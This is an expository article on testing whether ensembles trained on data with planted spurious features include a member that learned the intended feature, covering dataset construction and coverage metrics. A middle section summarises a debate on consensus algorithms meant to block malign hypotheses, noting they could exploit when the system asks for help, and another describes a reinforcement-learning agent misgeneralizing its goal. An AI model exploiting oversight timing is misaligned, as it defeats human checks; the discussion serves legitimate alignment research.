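# Measuring ensemble coverage of alternative hypotheses with planted spurious features

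## Why an ensemble should contain the intended hypothesis

Measuring ensemble coverage with planted spurious features is a way to test machine-learning systems whose training data leave open what the systems should learn. An experimenter builds a dataset in which two or more properties of the input predict the labels equally well, trains several models on it, and checks on new examples whether any of them learned the intended property. The group of models is an *ensemble* and each model is a *member*. People usually build ensembles because the average of several predictions tends to be more accurate than a single one. Here the ensemble is used as a set of candidate interpretations of the data, and the experimenter tests whether that set includes the intended one.

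### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier (a function from images to labels) labels images by the animal, and another labels them by the background. Both are right on every training photograph, and would be right on any further photograph with the same pairing of animal and background. For a photograph of a cow in the desert, however, the first classifier outputs "cow" and the second outputs "camel".

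A *feature* is a property of the input that a model can use for prediction. The animal is the *intended feature*, the one the designers want predictions to depend on. The background is a *spurious feature*, or shortcut, which predicts the label in training but not in every later setting. A *distribution shift* is a change in the kind of input between training and use. A *conflict example* is an input on which the two features point to different labels, such as the cow on sand. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general and rigorous definition, and that earlier researchers therefore worked with partly artificial datasets, where the features are easier to specify.

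The same problem occurs in medical imaging. Lee and colleagues cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

The cow and camel photographs fit both classifiers equally well, but the training procedure favours one of them. Neural networks tend to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore harder ones that predict just as well, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In the paper's example of white swans and bears, a very simple rule based on colour separates nearly all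 of them but fails on polar bears, while a more complicated rule based on shape handles polar bears too. On the paper's artificial datasets, the networks used only the simplest feature, even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones.

More data can cure this in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For a model $p$ and $N$ training examples, the quantity to minimise is

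$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. As $N$ grows, a complex feature that predicts better eventually pays for itself, and the networks that Marty and colleagues trained switched features along the path the formula predicts. The cow and camel data fall outside this cure. Both classifiers are perfect there, so $D(p)$ is zero for both, and the description cost alone decides at every value of $N$. A million more photographs of cows on grass change nothing.

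Training several networks instead of one does not automatically solve the problem either because, as Lee and colleagues point out, each network has the same bias.

### The set of hypotheses that fit the data

Lee and colleagues define the functions among which the training data cannot choose. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the functions under consideration and let $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ be the risk of $f$, its average loss on the training distribution $p$. The *ε-optimal set* is

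$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}.$$

For small ε, these are the data-consistent hypotheses. Held-out photographs from the same source cannot separate them, since all of them do well on those too. The set holds more than the two classifiers that come to mind first. Here are four rules that fit the cow and camel data perfectly:

| Rule | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass |
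|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | cow | camel | cow | camel |
| Go by the background | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| "Cow" only if animal and background both point to cow | cow | camel | camel | camel |
| "Cow" if either points to cow | cow | camel | cow | cow |

When the class of functions is rich, the full set is far too large to search. Lee and colleagues shrink it by fixing a list of unlabelled inputs and treating any two functions that agree on the whole list as one. With two labels and $n$ inputs, this leaves at most $2^n$ distinct hypotheses, however large $\mathcal{F}$ is. If the list holds only cows on grass and camels on sand, the four rules count as one hypothesis. Adding a cow on sand splits them into two pairs, and adding a camel on grass as well separates all four. The choice of list therefore determines which differences count, and some methods also train the ensemble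 members to disagree on it.

*Coverage* is the extent to which each hypothesis on a stated list has at least one ensemble member that behaves like it on new inputs. For the cow and camel data, the list would normally have two entries, animal and background. A member that follows the third or fourth rule fits the training data but covers neither hypothesis.

### What a right member buys

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, name two uses for an ensemble that covers the alternative hypotheses. A user can pick out the desired member with a few labels from the new setting, or keep all the members and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

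The second use has an older theory behind it. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that may output "I don't know". An adversary picks a target function from a class $H$ that the learner knows, then presents inputs one by one. For each input, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", in which case it sees the true label. The probability that any answer in a run is off by more than a set tolerance must stay below a set limit, and the number of "I don't know" outputs must stay under a bound.

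When $H$ is finite and the labels have no noise, an algorithm can meet these demands by keeping every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If all the remaining hypotheses give the same output for a new input, the algorithm gives that output. If they differ, it requests the label and removes every hypothesis that predicted it incorrectly. Each request removes at least one hypothesis and never the target, so the algorithm makes at most $|H| - 1$ requests. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever present, unless one particular other regular is there to stop it. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 379 observations to predict whether any evening will have a fight, although more than a million different groups could turn up.

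When the ensemble contains both the animal classifier and the background classifier, the system needs only one human label to resolve the cow and camel problem. The two classifiers agree on a cow on grass, so the system outputs their shared prediction. They disagree on a cow on sand, so the system requests a label, and a person's answer of "cow" rules out the background classifier.

Taylor et al. (2016) list the detection of such under-determined inputs first among eight research topics, and they cite Li and colleagues as a precedent for guarantees of zero significant mistakes. A learner that may never err can need a number of requests exponential in the number of variables $n$ to learn rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold together. If it may guess, it can learn the same rules with at most $n + 1$ mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam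 and Blum, 2010) analyses the intermediate case, where the learner may make a limited number of mistakes and so needs fewer requests.

All of this depends on the target being in $H$. Suppose we replace the pool's animal classifier with a second background classifier, so that one member uses the colour of the ground and the other uses its texture. Given a cow on sand, both output "camel". Because they agree, the system answers "camel" and requests no label that could correct it. Adding a hundred more members of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look better supported. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bound on requests should hold even when the target lies outside the class, but that the answers may then be inaccurate. With two labels, the algorithm also cannot discover that the target is missing, because it requests a label only when at least one hypothesis predicts each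 option, so some hypothesis always remains consistent with the true label.

### Is the right hypothesis in the pool?

Researchers disagree about how safe it is to assume that an ensemble contains the intended hypothesis. Both sides appear in the discussion under Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), a post about inner alignment, which is roughly the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective its training rewarded. Demski describes a "consensus algorithm" that collects, say, the 100 most probable hypotheses, or the results of 100 training runs, and produces output only when they all agree. Suppose at least one of the hundred is harmless and always at least as accurate as the rest. Then a malign hypothesis, meaning one that would produce catastrophic output, can only match the harmless one or block the output by disagreeing.

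The argument is valid, but Demski largely disputes its assumption. If a training method yields a safe system 10% of the time, Demski estimates that around ten runs are needed for a high chance of including one, and around 10,000 if the rate is 0.01%. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, since ten independent runs at 10% include a safe system with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%, and reaching 99% takes 44 runs. Independence is also doubtful. Demski expects success or failure to be almost entirely correlated across runs of one method, and if the correlation were perfect, additional runs would not raise the chance of including a safe system.

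The harmless hypothesis also has to stay in the pool. Demski imagines a system that learns to imitate a person called Sally. A harmless hypothesis happens to predict her views on flowers, and a malign one her views on butter. When butter becomes the main theme of Sally's life for a while, the harmless hypothesis makes repeated errors and drops out of the top hundred.

Demski was answering Michael Cohen, who had proposed a consensus method for imitating a human demonstrator. The paper behind that proposal, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), includes a worked example with about half a million candidate models of the demonstrator. The true demonstrator takes the same form as the candidates, so the pool contains the right hypothesis by construction. Demski estimates that a pool would need $10^{100}$ candidates to include an exact copy of a real person, and calls that estimate conservative.

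Cohen thinks an exact copy is the wrong standard. On this view, it is enough that malign hypotheses do not gain much more weight than harmless ones, and for every malign hypothesis that includes facts about butter, there should be a harmless one that includes them too. Cohen also disputes how much extra work the consensus method takes, because any search good enough to find one strong hypothesis must consider many, and the method merely keeps the runners-up. Demski replies that neural network training does not work like that, because it adjusts a single hypothesis by following a gradient and has no runners-up to keep.

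Demski has the stronger argument on this point for neural networks. Cohen concedes part of it and does not claim to have a method of generating hypotheses that reliably includes harmless ones. Cohen describes the remaining problem as extracting diverse models from a network. Coverage would not settle the whole dispute, because the objection Demski treats as decisive is that malign hypotheses could choose when the system asks for help and exploit the timing.

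### The same ambiguity in goals

An agent that learns by reward can face the cow and camel problem when learning which goal to pursue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as skilfully as before. "Go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, because the coin was always beside a wall, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go to the right" over "go to the wall".

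The success rate alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Being better at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

Varying the training data fixes the fault. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But someone has to know that position is the shortcut before they can vary it, and it is hard to guess which feature a network will rely on. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour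 over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes with coloured shapes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour.

We can use an ensemble to test, rather than guess, whether any member learns the intended feature. For example, we can train several agents on the original levels, then move the coin and see whether any of them turns back for it. Or we can train several classifiers on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, then see whether any of them recognizes a cow on sand.

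## Building training data in which two features cannot be told apart

To run such a test, an experimenter needs training examples on which two features always agree and new examples on which they disagree. Features of this sort are *planted*: the experimenter either put them into the data or selected the data for them, and so knows how each one relates to the label. Two planted features with two values each sort the inputs into a grid of four cells. Here is the grid for a widely used dataset in which every input joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle:

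| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 0** | training, label A | conflict, held out |
| **Digit 1** | conflict, held out | training, label B |

The experimenter trains the network on the two matching cells, zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and holds out the two conflict cells. Given a zero joined to a truck, an ensemble member that classifies by the digit outputs "A", and a member that classifies by the vehicle outputs "B".

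Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, write the training distribution for this design as a formula. Let $C$ and $S$ be the two features (colour and shape, say), let $Y$ be the label, and code each of them as 0 or 1. Then

$$P(C=c,\, S=s,\, Y=y) = \begin{cases} 1/2 & \text{if } c = s = y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The formula is symmetric in $C$ and $S$, so the data don't show which feature is intended. The experimenter chooses, usually picking the harder feature because networks already tend to learn the easier one through simplicity bias.

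### Joining and recolouring images

Shah and colleagues made the digit and vehicle dataset from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept only the 0s, 1s, cars and trucks. They added a blank border to each digit image to match the size of the photographs, and copied its single channel into all three colour channels. They stacked each digit and photograph into one image 64 pixels high and 32 wide. They paired every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck, producing 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The digit is much easier to classify than the vehicle. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that the middle pixels are enough to tell a 0 from a 1.

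The 10,000 test images come from the same two cells as the training images. To get conflict examples, Lee and colleagues paired digits and vehicles from the validation parts of the two collections without correlation, so zeros appeared with both trucks and cars.

Pagliardini and colleagues call stacked images of this kind "dominoes", and made another set from digits and pictures of coats and dresses. Other researchers join four images to plant four features. In Pagliardini and colleagues' Colored MNIST, the shortcut is the colour of the digit itself, with every 1 pink, every 5 orange, and so on through the ten digits. The ten-by-ten grid then has 10 matching cells and 90 conflict cells. Colours are random in the test images, so about one image in ten still has its usual colour.

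### Deleting the counterexamples

An experimenter can also start from a dataset in which two features agree most of the time and delete the examples where they disagree. Lee and colleagues did this to three existing datasets and added "CC", for complete correlation, to each dataset's name.

One of the three is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), oceans and lakes count as water, bamboo and broadleaf forests count as land, and 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Deleting the 240 mismatched images gives Waterbirds-CC. (Lee and colleagues'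 appendix attaches these counts to the wrong birds; *SwordBench* (2026) has the two large ones the right way round.)

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 annotated attributes. Daniels and colleagues take hair colour as the intended feature and gender as the shortcut, and train only on blond women and dark-haired men. This excludes all the blond men, who are few, and all the dark-haired women, who are common. Lee and colleagues instead build four versions from other pairs of attributes, such as a slightly open mouth and lipstick. Scores on "CelebA-CC" from the two papers are therefore for different tasks.

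Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). Contradictions contain a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") more often than the other pairs do. Three labels and one yes-or-no feature make six cells, and deleting examples cannot make the feature predict all three labels. Lee and colleagues keep all three labels, so a model trained on their version still has to learn something besides negation. Daniels and colleagues restore the 2 by 2 grid by merging entailment and neutral into one label, then keeping only contradictions with a negation word and other pairs without one.

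Later papers use the same method. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trains on 4,038 restaurant reviews in which every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative review does, and tests on 4,279 counterexamples. *SpurBreast* (2025) selects real breast scans so that positive cases always have one property and negative cases another. Deleting examples keeps the data realistic, but it works only for annotated features.

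### Writing passages to order

With a language model, an experimenter can fill every cell directly. Suppose one feature is the language of a passage, Spanish or English, and the other is whether it contains source code or only prose. The construction goes like this:

1. Define each value. "Contains code", for instance, means at least one line of actual source code.
2. List topics that suit both code and prose, such as checking whether a word reads the same backwards, and use the same list for every cell.
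3. For each topic and cell, prompt a language model to write a passage with both required values.
4. Have another model label each passage for language and for code separately, and discard any passage that landed in the wrong cell.
5. Train on Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. Hold out Spanish prose and English code.

The labels are the letters X and Y because a label such as "code" could indicate to a pretrained model which feature the experimenter has in mind. A classifier that labels Spanish prose X and English code Y is classifying by language, as classifiers trained on this pair tend to do.

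Before language models wrote well enough to generate this kind of data, researchers used templates. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", and every negative training sentence has neither. Templates give exact control over both features but produce some odd sentences, such as one about a lawyer sinking canoes.

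### Complete and incomplete correlation

In the original Waterbirds data, the background doesn't match the label in 240 of 4,795 training images, so a rule based on background has a training error of 5%. If we measure loss by error rate, that rule is outside the ε-optimal set when ε is below 0.05. In Waterbirds-CC the correlation is complete, meaning the background matches the label in every training image, so the background rule stays in the set even at ε = 0.

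Many methods for incomplete correlations work by giving the counterexamples more weight. Sagawa and colleagues studied one called Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on whichever cell has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right].$$

Here $g$ runs over the cells in the training data, $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in cell $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$. The 56 waterbirds on land now matter as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. But a large network can memorise 56 images. An ordinary network classified every Waterbirds training image correctly but reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst test cell. Group DRO reached 86.0% when the researchers stopped training early, before the network could fit all the training images.

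*Just Train Twice* does not require labels for which cell each training image belongs to. It trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

Under complete correlation, neither method has any counterexamples to work with. The conflict cells are empty, so Group DRO's maximum never covers them. A model that has learned the shortcut gets every training example right, so, as Pagliardini and colleagues explain, there are no errors to give extra weight to. The problem extends to any reweighting of the training data. Give example $i$ any weight $w_i \ge 0$, and let $\ell$ count errors. Then

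$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell(f_{\text{digit}}(x_i), y_i) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell(f_{\text{vehicle}}(x_i), y_i) = 0,$$

because each term is zero for both rules. When Lee and colleagues tried these methods on Waterbirds-CC, *Just Train Twice* got 26.5% of its worst cell right and Group DRO 47.1%, both below the 50% expected from coin flips.

The missing information has to come from outside the labelled data. The methods of Lee et al. and Daniels et al. get part of it from unlabelled inputs that include conflict examples. Two of their terms are easy to confuse. Lee et al.'s *mix ratio* describes the labelled training data, while Daniels et al.'s *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled target inputs on which the planted features disagree.

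| Value | Mix ratio (labelled training data) | Mix rate (unlabelled target data) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | complete correlation | no conflict examples |
| 0.5 | partway between the extremes | half the inputs are conflict examples |
| 1 | same distribution as the target set, no correlation | every input is a conflict example |

A mix ratio of 1 makes the task easy because the labels then show which feature counts, whereas a mix rate of 1 reveals no labels. Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 but kept the two features completely correlated in the labelled data throughout, which is a mix ratio of 0 in the other paper's terms.

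### What can spoil the design

Each planted feature must be learnable on its own. If no member sorts images by vehicle, the network may be unable to tell cars from trucks, in which case the result does not measure coverage. Warstadt and colleagues guarded against this with a control task for each of their nine features, in which that feature alone determined the label. They compared a model's preference between two features only if the model had passed both controls. They also dropped several candidate features after early trials, including the presence of a pair of antonyms in a sentence, which only their most heavily pretrained model could learn to spot.

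The correlation must also be exact. A few stray counterexamples may be enough to teach a network which feature counts, and the experimenter would then credit the ensemble with finding an interpretation that the labels had already revealed. Warstadt and colleagues tested this by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples that favoured the grammatical feature. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer counterexamples to switch to that feature, and the model with the most pretraining needed few or none. In a dataset made by deletion, the correlation is only as exact as the annotations. For example, a blond man whom an annotator marked as a woman stays in the hair-colour version of CelebA-CC as a counterexample.

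Length and topic can also predict the label. If every code passage is longer than every prose passage in all four cells, a member that only measures length will give the same answers as one that recognises code. The experimenter would then report that the ensemble had covered a feature that no member had learned. Matching the lengths of the held-out passages makes it possible to distinguish these members. A member could still learn length from the training cells and follow neither planted feature, so it is safer to match lengths there too. Topic causes the same problem if the code passages are about sorting lists and the prose passages are about holidays, so all the cells share one list of topics.

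Reusing material across datasets is another source of leakage. Warstadt and colleagues generated training and test sentences from separate templates, and for tasks that depend on knowing particular words, they used different words in the two sets. They also tested models on matching-cell sentences from the new templates, where both features point to the same answer. If a model fails on those, its errors on conflict sentences may come from the unfamiliar templates rather than a preference for one feature. Pagliardini and colleagues likewise kept the images in their unlabelled sets out of the training and test sets, and *SpurBreast* divides its scans by patient.

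Finally, both conflict cells need enough examples. As with the four cow and camel rules, filling only one of the two cells leaves some rules indistinguishable. Small cells also make scores noisy. By the counts in *SwordBench*, the Waterbirds test set has about 2,255 landbirds and only 642 waterbirds on each background, although *AIM* (2025) describes the images as equally distributed over the four cells. For an accuracy near 60%, 642 images give a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, whereas 56 images would give about 13. The CelebA-CC target data of Daniels and colleagues are much less balanced. At a mix rate of 0.5, dark-haired women make up 49% of the images and blond men 1%. A thousand such images contain about ten blond men, so one mistake changes the accuracy in that cell by about ten percentage points.

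## Scoring whether any member learned the intended feature

To score an ensemble, we need a test set in which the planted features are no longer correlated, with cows and camels each appearing equally often on grass and sand. On this *decorrelated* set, we can score each member's predictions twice, once against the animal and once against the background.

### The definition

Let $C_1, \dots, C_F$ be the planted features, where $C_j(x)$ is the label that feature $j$ indicates for input $x$, and let $f_1, \dots, f_M$ be the ensemble members. The accuracy of member $i$ against feature $j$ on the decorrelated test distribution $q$ is

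$$A_{ij} = P_{x \sim q}\left[f_i(x) = C_j(x)\right].$$

For each feature $j$, we keep only the best member's accuracy, $A_j^* = \max_i A_{ij}$. Lee and colleagues report this accuracy for images joined from four collections, using a separate decorrelated test for each of the four features.

A raw accuracy means little without two reference points. The lower one is chance, $c$, which is 50% for two equally common labels. The upper one is $u_j$, the accuracy of a model with the same architecture whose training data left feature $j$ as the only predictor of the label. The normalised score is

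$$s_j = \frac{A_j^* - c}{u_j - c}.$$

A score of 0 means that no member beats guessing on the feature. A score of 1 means that the best member does as well as a model that had nothing else to learn. The ensemble's coverage is the whole list $s_1, \dots, s_F$. If we need a single number, the smallest score is safer than the average, because a high score on an easy feature can hide a missing one in the average. (How often a fresh set of random seeds would do as well is a separate quantity, which takes repeated runs to estimate.)

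Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, measured the upper reference points for a four-part collage of a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained the same small network four times, each time randomising all the parts but one. It reached 99.7% on the digit but only 68.7% on the photograph. They then trained 96 models to differ from one another on collages where all four parts predicted the label. The highest accuracies among these models were 95.8% on the digit and 61.7% on the photograph. The normalised scores are 0.92 and 0.63, so the best photograph model achieved well over half of the above-chance accuracy this network could reach, although 61.7% looks close to failure.

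The upper reference point depends on the network and the images as well as the feature. As Lee and colleagues note, each picture in these collages is only 8 by 8 pixels, which loses much of the detail. The score becomes unstable when $u_j$ is close to chance. With $u_j$ at 52%, a lucky gain of one percentage point raises the score by 0.5, so dropping the feature is better.

The lower reference point is only right if the test set is balanced. If a share $r$ of the test inputs are conflict examples, a perfect background classifier has an accuracy of $1 - r$ against the animal label. At $r = 0.1$ that is 90%, without any ability to recognise animals. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) calls the share of inputs where background and animal agree, $1 - r$, the *spurious ratio*, and calls a set balanced when this ratio is 0.5.

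### Three members and 400 photographs

In this example, the test set has 400 photographs, 100 in each cell, and the ensemble has three members. One classifies by the background and one by the animal. The third blends the two, outputting "cow" only if the animal and the background both indicate a cow. The table gives each member's number of correct answers in each cell, scored against the animal label, and its overall accuracy against each label.

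| Member | Cow on grass | Camel on sand | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Accuracy, animal | Accuracy, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Animal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| Blend | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 75% | 75% |

The background member's 50% is the average of a perfect score on the matching cells and zero on the conflict cells. A member that guesses at random also gets 50% overall, but it gets about 50% on the conflict cells too. With two labels, a member's accuracies against the animal and the background add up to 100% on the conflict cells, so a member that scores zero against the animal label scores 100% against the background label.

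If single-feature models would be perfect on this task, the three-member ensemble scores 1 on both features. Without the animal member, the blend becomes the best remaining member on the animal label, with 75% accuracy, and the normalised score for the animal falls only to 0.5. But the blend hasn't half-learned to recognise animals, since it labels every cow on sand "camel".

A member that follows the animal but misclassifies a quarter of the photographs in every cell also scores 0.5. It is easy to distinguish from the blend if the experimenter reports the whole table of accuracies. The error-prone member gets 75% against the animal label and 50% against the background label, while the blend gets 75% against both.

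### What other measures miss

The blend disagrees with the background member on the 100 camels on grass, and with the animal member on the 100 cows on sand. So disagreement alone is not evidence that a member has learned another feature. Comparing four two-member ensembles shows how wrong the usual measures can be. The fourth ensemble pairs the blend (the "both" rule) with a member that outputs "cow" if either the animal or the background indicates cow (the "either" rule).

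| Members | Best on animal | Best on background | Matched error | Worst cell, animal | Disagreement | Averaged ensemble, animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Background twice | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Animal twice | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| "Both" and "either" | 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The **disagreement rate** is the share of test inputs on which the members give different answers. The "both" and "either" rules disagree on all 200 conflict examples, just as the animal and background members do, yet they cover neither feature. Lee and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a function is paired with an "adversary" that uses the same features but outputs the opposite answer on every target input.

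Training can produce such a pair. For a toy task with points in a square, Benoit and colleagues prove that a method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled input learns the exact inverse of the shortcut when the unlabelled set is balanced. The inverse of our background member would output "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand. It would classify the animal correctly on every conflict example and incorrectly on every matching example. An experimenter who tested only on conflict examples would mistake it for an animal classifier, so the test also needs the matching cells.

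**Accuracy of the averaged ensemble.** Averaging the members' outputs can hide coverage. As Pagliardini and colleagues explain, when two confident members disagree, their average is evenly split, so the ensemble can only guess at random. In the table, the pair that covers both features scores 75% against the animal label, while the pair of identical animal classifiers scores 100%.

Teney and colleagues therefore report separate scores for the average member, the averaged ensemble and the best member. In one experiment they trained 64 networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then tested them on art paintings. The averaged ensemble got 84.62% whether or not they had trained the members to differ. The best member got 86.80% with that training and 85.71% without it.

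An oracle that picks a correct member separately for each input overstates coverage, which requires the same member to be right across the whole test set. On any conflict example, one of the two rules, "both" or "either", is right about the animal, so an oracle choosing between them would score 100% although neither rule recognises animals. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that oracle choice improved on the best member in every language-model ensemble tested, while a majority vote rarely did.

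**Accuracy after matching.** Daniels and colleagues train as many members as there are features and pair each member with a different feature. Their *diverse generalization error* adds up the resulting error rates:

$$\epsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{F} P_{x \sim p_T}\left[f_i(x) \ne C_{\pi(i)}(x)\right],$$

where $p_T$ is the target distribution and $\pi$ is the pairing. Finding the pairing takes labels on the test data, as tuning a method on target accuracy does.

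Pairing prevents one member from counting twice. Suppose an ensemble consists of the "both" rule and a random guesser. The best-member accuracies are 75% for the animal and 75% for the background, both from the same member. With pairing, the guesser must be matched to one of the features, and the error is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. However, the summed error does not show how much comes from each feature. In the table, two identical background classifiers, two identical animal classifiers and the pair of blends all have an error of 0.5, although the first two ensembles each cover one feature perfectly and the pair of blends covers neither.

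Scoring against both labels can reveal a difference that doesn't show up when scoring against the intended label alone. Daniels and colleagues compared a version of their method, ACE, with Lee and colleagues' DivDis on the original Waterbirds data, leaving in its few images of birds on mismatched backgrounds. The two methods had similar accuracy on the birds (92.8% for ACE and 91.0% for DivDis), but ACE was more accurate on the backgrounds (90.7% compared with 72.9%).

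**Worst-group accuracy** is a member's accuracy in its worst cell, usually marked against the intended label only. It exposes shortcuts well. On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary network trained by Lee and colleagues got 60.5% on average, better than guessing, but 7.0% in its worst cell. Worst-group accuracy is also zero for the background member, its inverse and both blends, none of which recognises the animal.

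This score cannot show whether any member learned a feature other than the intended one. An ensemble of two identical animal classifiers gets 100%, the same as an ensemble that covers both features. To tell them apart, we can compute worst-cell accuracy against each planted feature in turn and take the best member each time. Both blends then get zero on both features. These scores are noisier because each depends on a single cell, and they tend to be too low because each is the lowest of four noisy numbers.

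**Correlation with each input dimension.** When each feature is a single number in the input, we can correlate that number with the model's output. Lee and colleagues did this for a toy task with three input dimensions. They scaled each model's three correlations to add up to one and plotted the model as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the three dimensions. Independently trained models used all three dimensions about equally, so they were near the middle, while models trained to disagree were much closer to the corners.

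The plot shows blends but doesn't distinguish one blend from another. If we code cow and grass as 1 and camel and sand as 0, the outputs of the "both" rule and the "either" rule each have a correlation of 0.58 with the animal and 0.58 with the background. The two rules would land on the same point, although they disagree on every conflict example. The method also can't be applied directly to photographs, because no single pixel stands for "cow".

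**Mean log-odds on conflict examples.** Accuracy ignores how confident a model is. A Redwood Research project on text classifiers, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, uses confidence to measure which of two features a classifier follows. In terms of cows and camels, let $p(x)$ be the probability the model assigns to the answer that the animal indicates. The measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{cow on sand}} \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{camel on grass}} \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\right).$$

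$\Delta$ is positive when the model follows the animal and negative when it follows the background. It is measured in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Log-odds distinguish levels of confidence that look similar as probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.99 is 4.6 nats, and 0.9999 is 9.2 nats. For an ensemble, we would compute $\Delta$ for every member and look for one that is clearly positive and one that is clearly negative.

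Even an average well away from zero can mislead. If nine conflict examples have log-odds of −1 and a tenth has +20, the mean is +1.1, although the model followed the background in nine of the ten. An average near zero is even harder to interpret. The "both" rule outputs "camel" in both conflict cells. This is strong evidence for the background in one cell and for the animal in the other, so the two cancel. A model that outputs "camel" for every photograph gets the same result.

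In practice, when two features were about equally strong, around 40% of the project's fine-tuning runs collapsed to a model that confidently gave one label to nearly everything. Reporting the conflict cells separately shows the cancellation. The matching cells distinguish the "both" rule from the constant answer, because only the "both" rule gets cows on grass right. For most pairs of features, the two conflict cells were fairly close, with a median gap of 1.3 nats.

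### Having the right member and finding it

Coverage does not measure whether a user could tell which member to trust. Benoit and colleagues treat selection as a separate stage, less critical than training the ensemble because selection cannot supply a missing hypothesis. In their experiments, they assume an oracle that always picks the best member. The best member's accuracy is therefore the upper limit for any rule that chooses one member.

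How many labels the choice takes depends on how different the members are. Lee and colleagues show that, with $N$ members, labelling

$$m = \frac{2\left(\ln 2N - \ln \delta\right)}{\Delta_{12}^2}$$

randomly chosen target inputs is enough to find the best one with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\Delta_{12}$ is the difference in error rate between the best and the second-best member. With only the animal and background members, $\Delta_{12}$ is 0.5, and 36 labels are enough for 95% confidence. Adding the blend halves the difference to 0.25 and raises the number to 154. A member that covers nothing can therefore make the right one harder to find.

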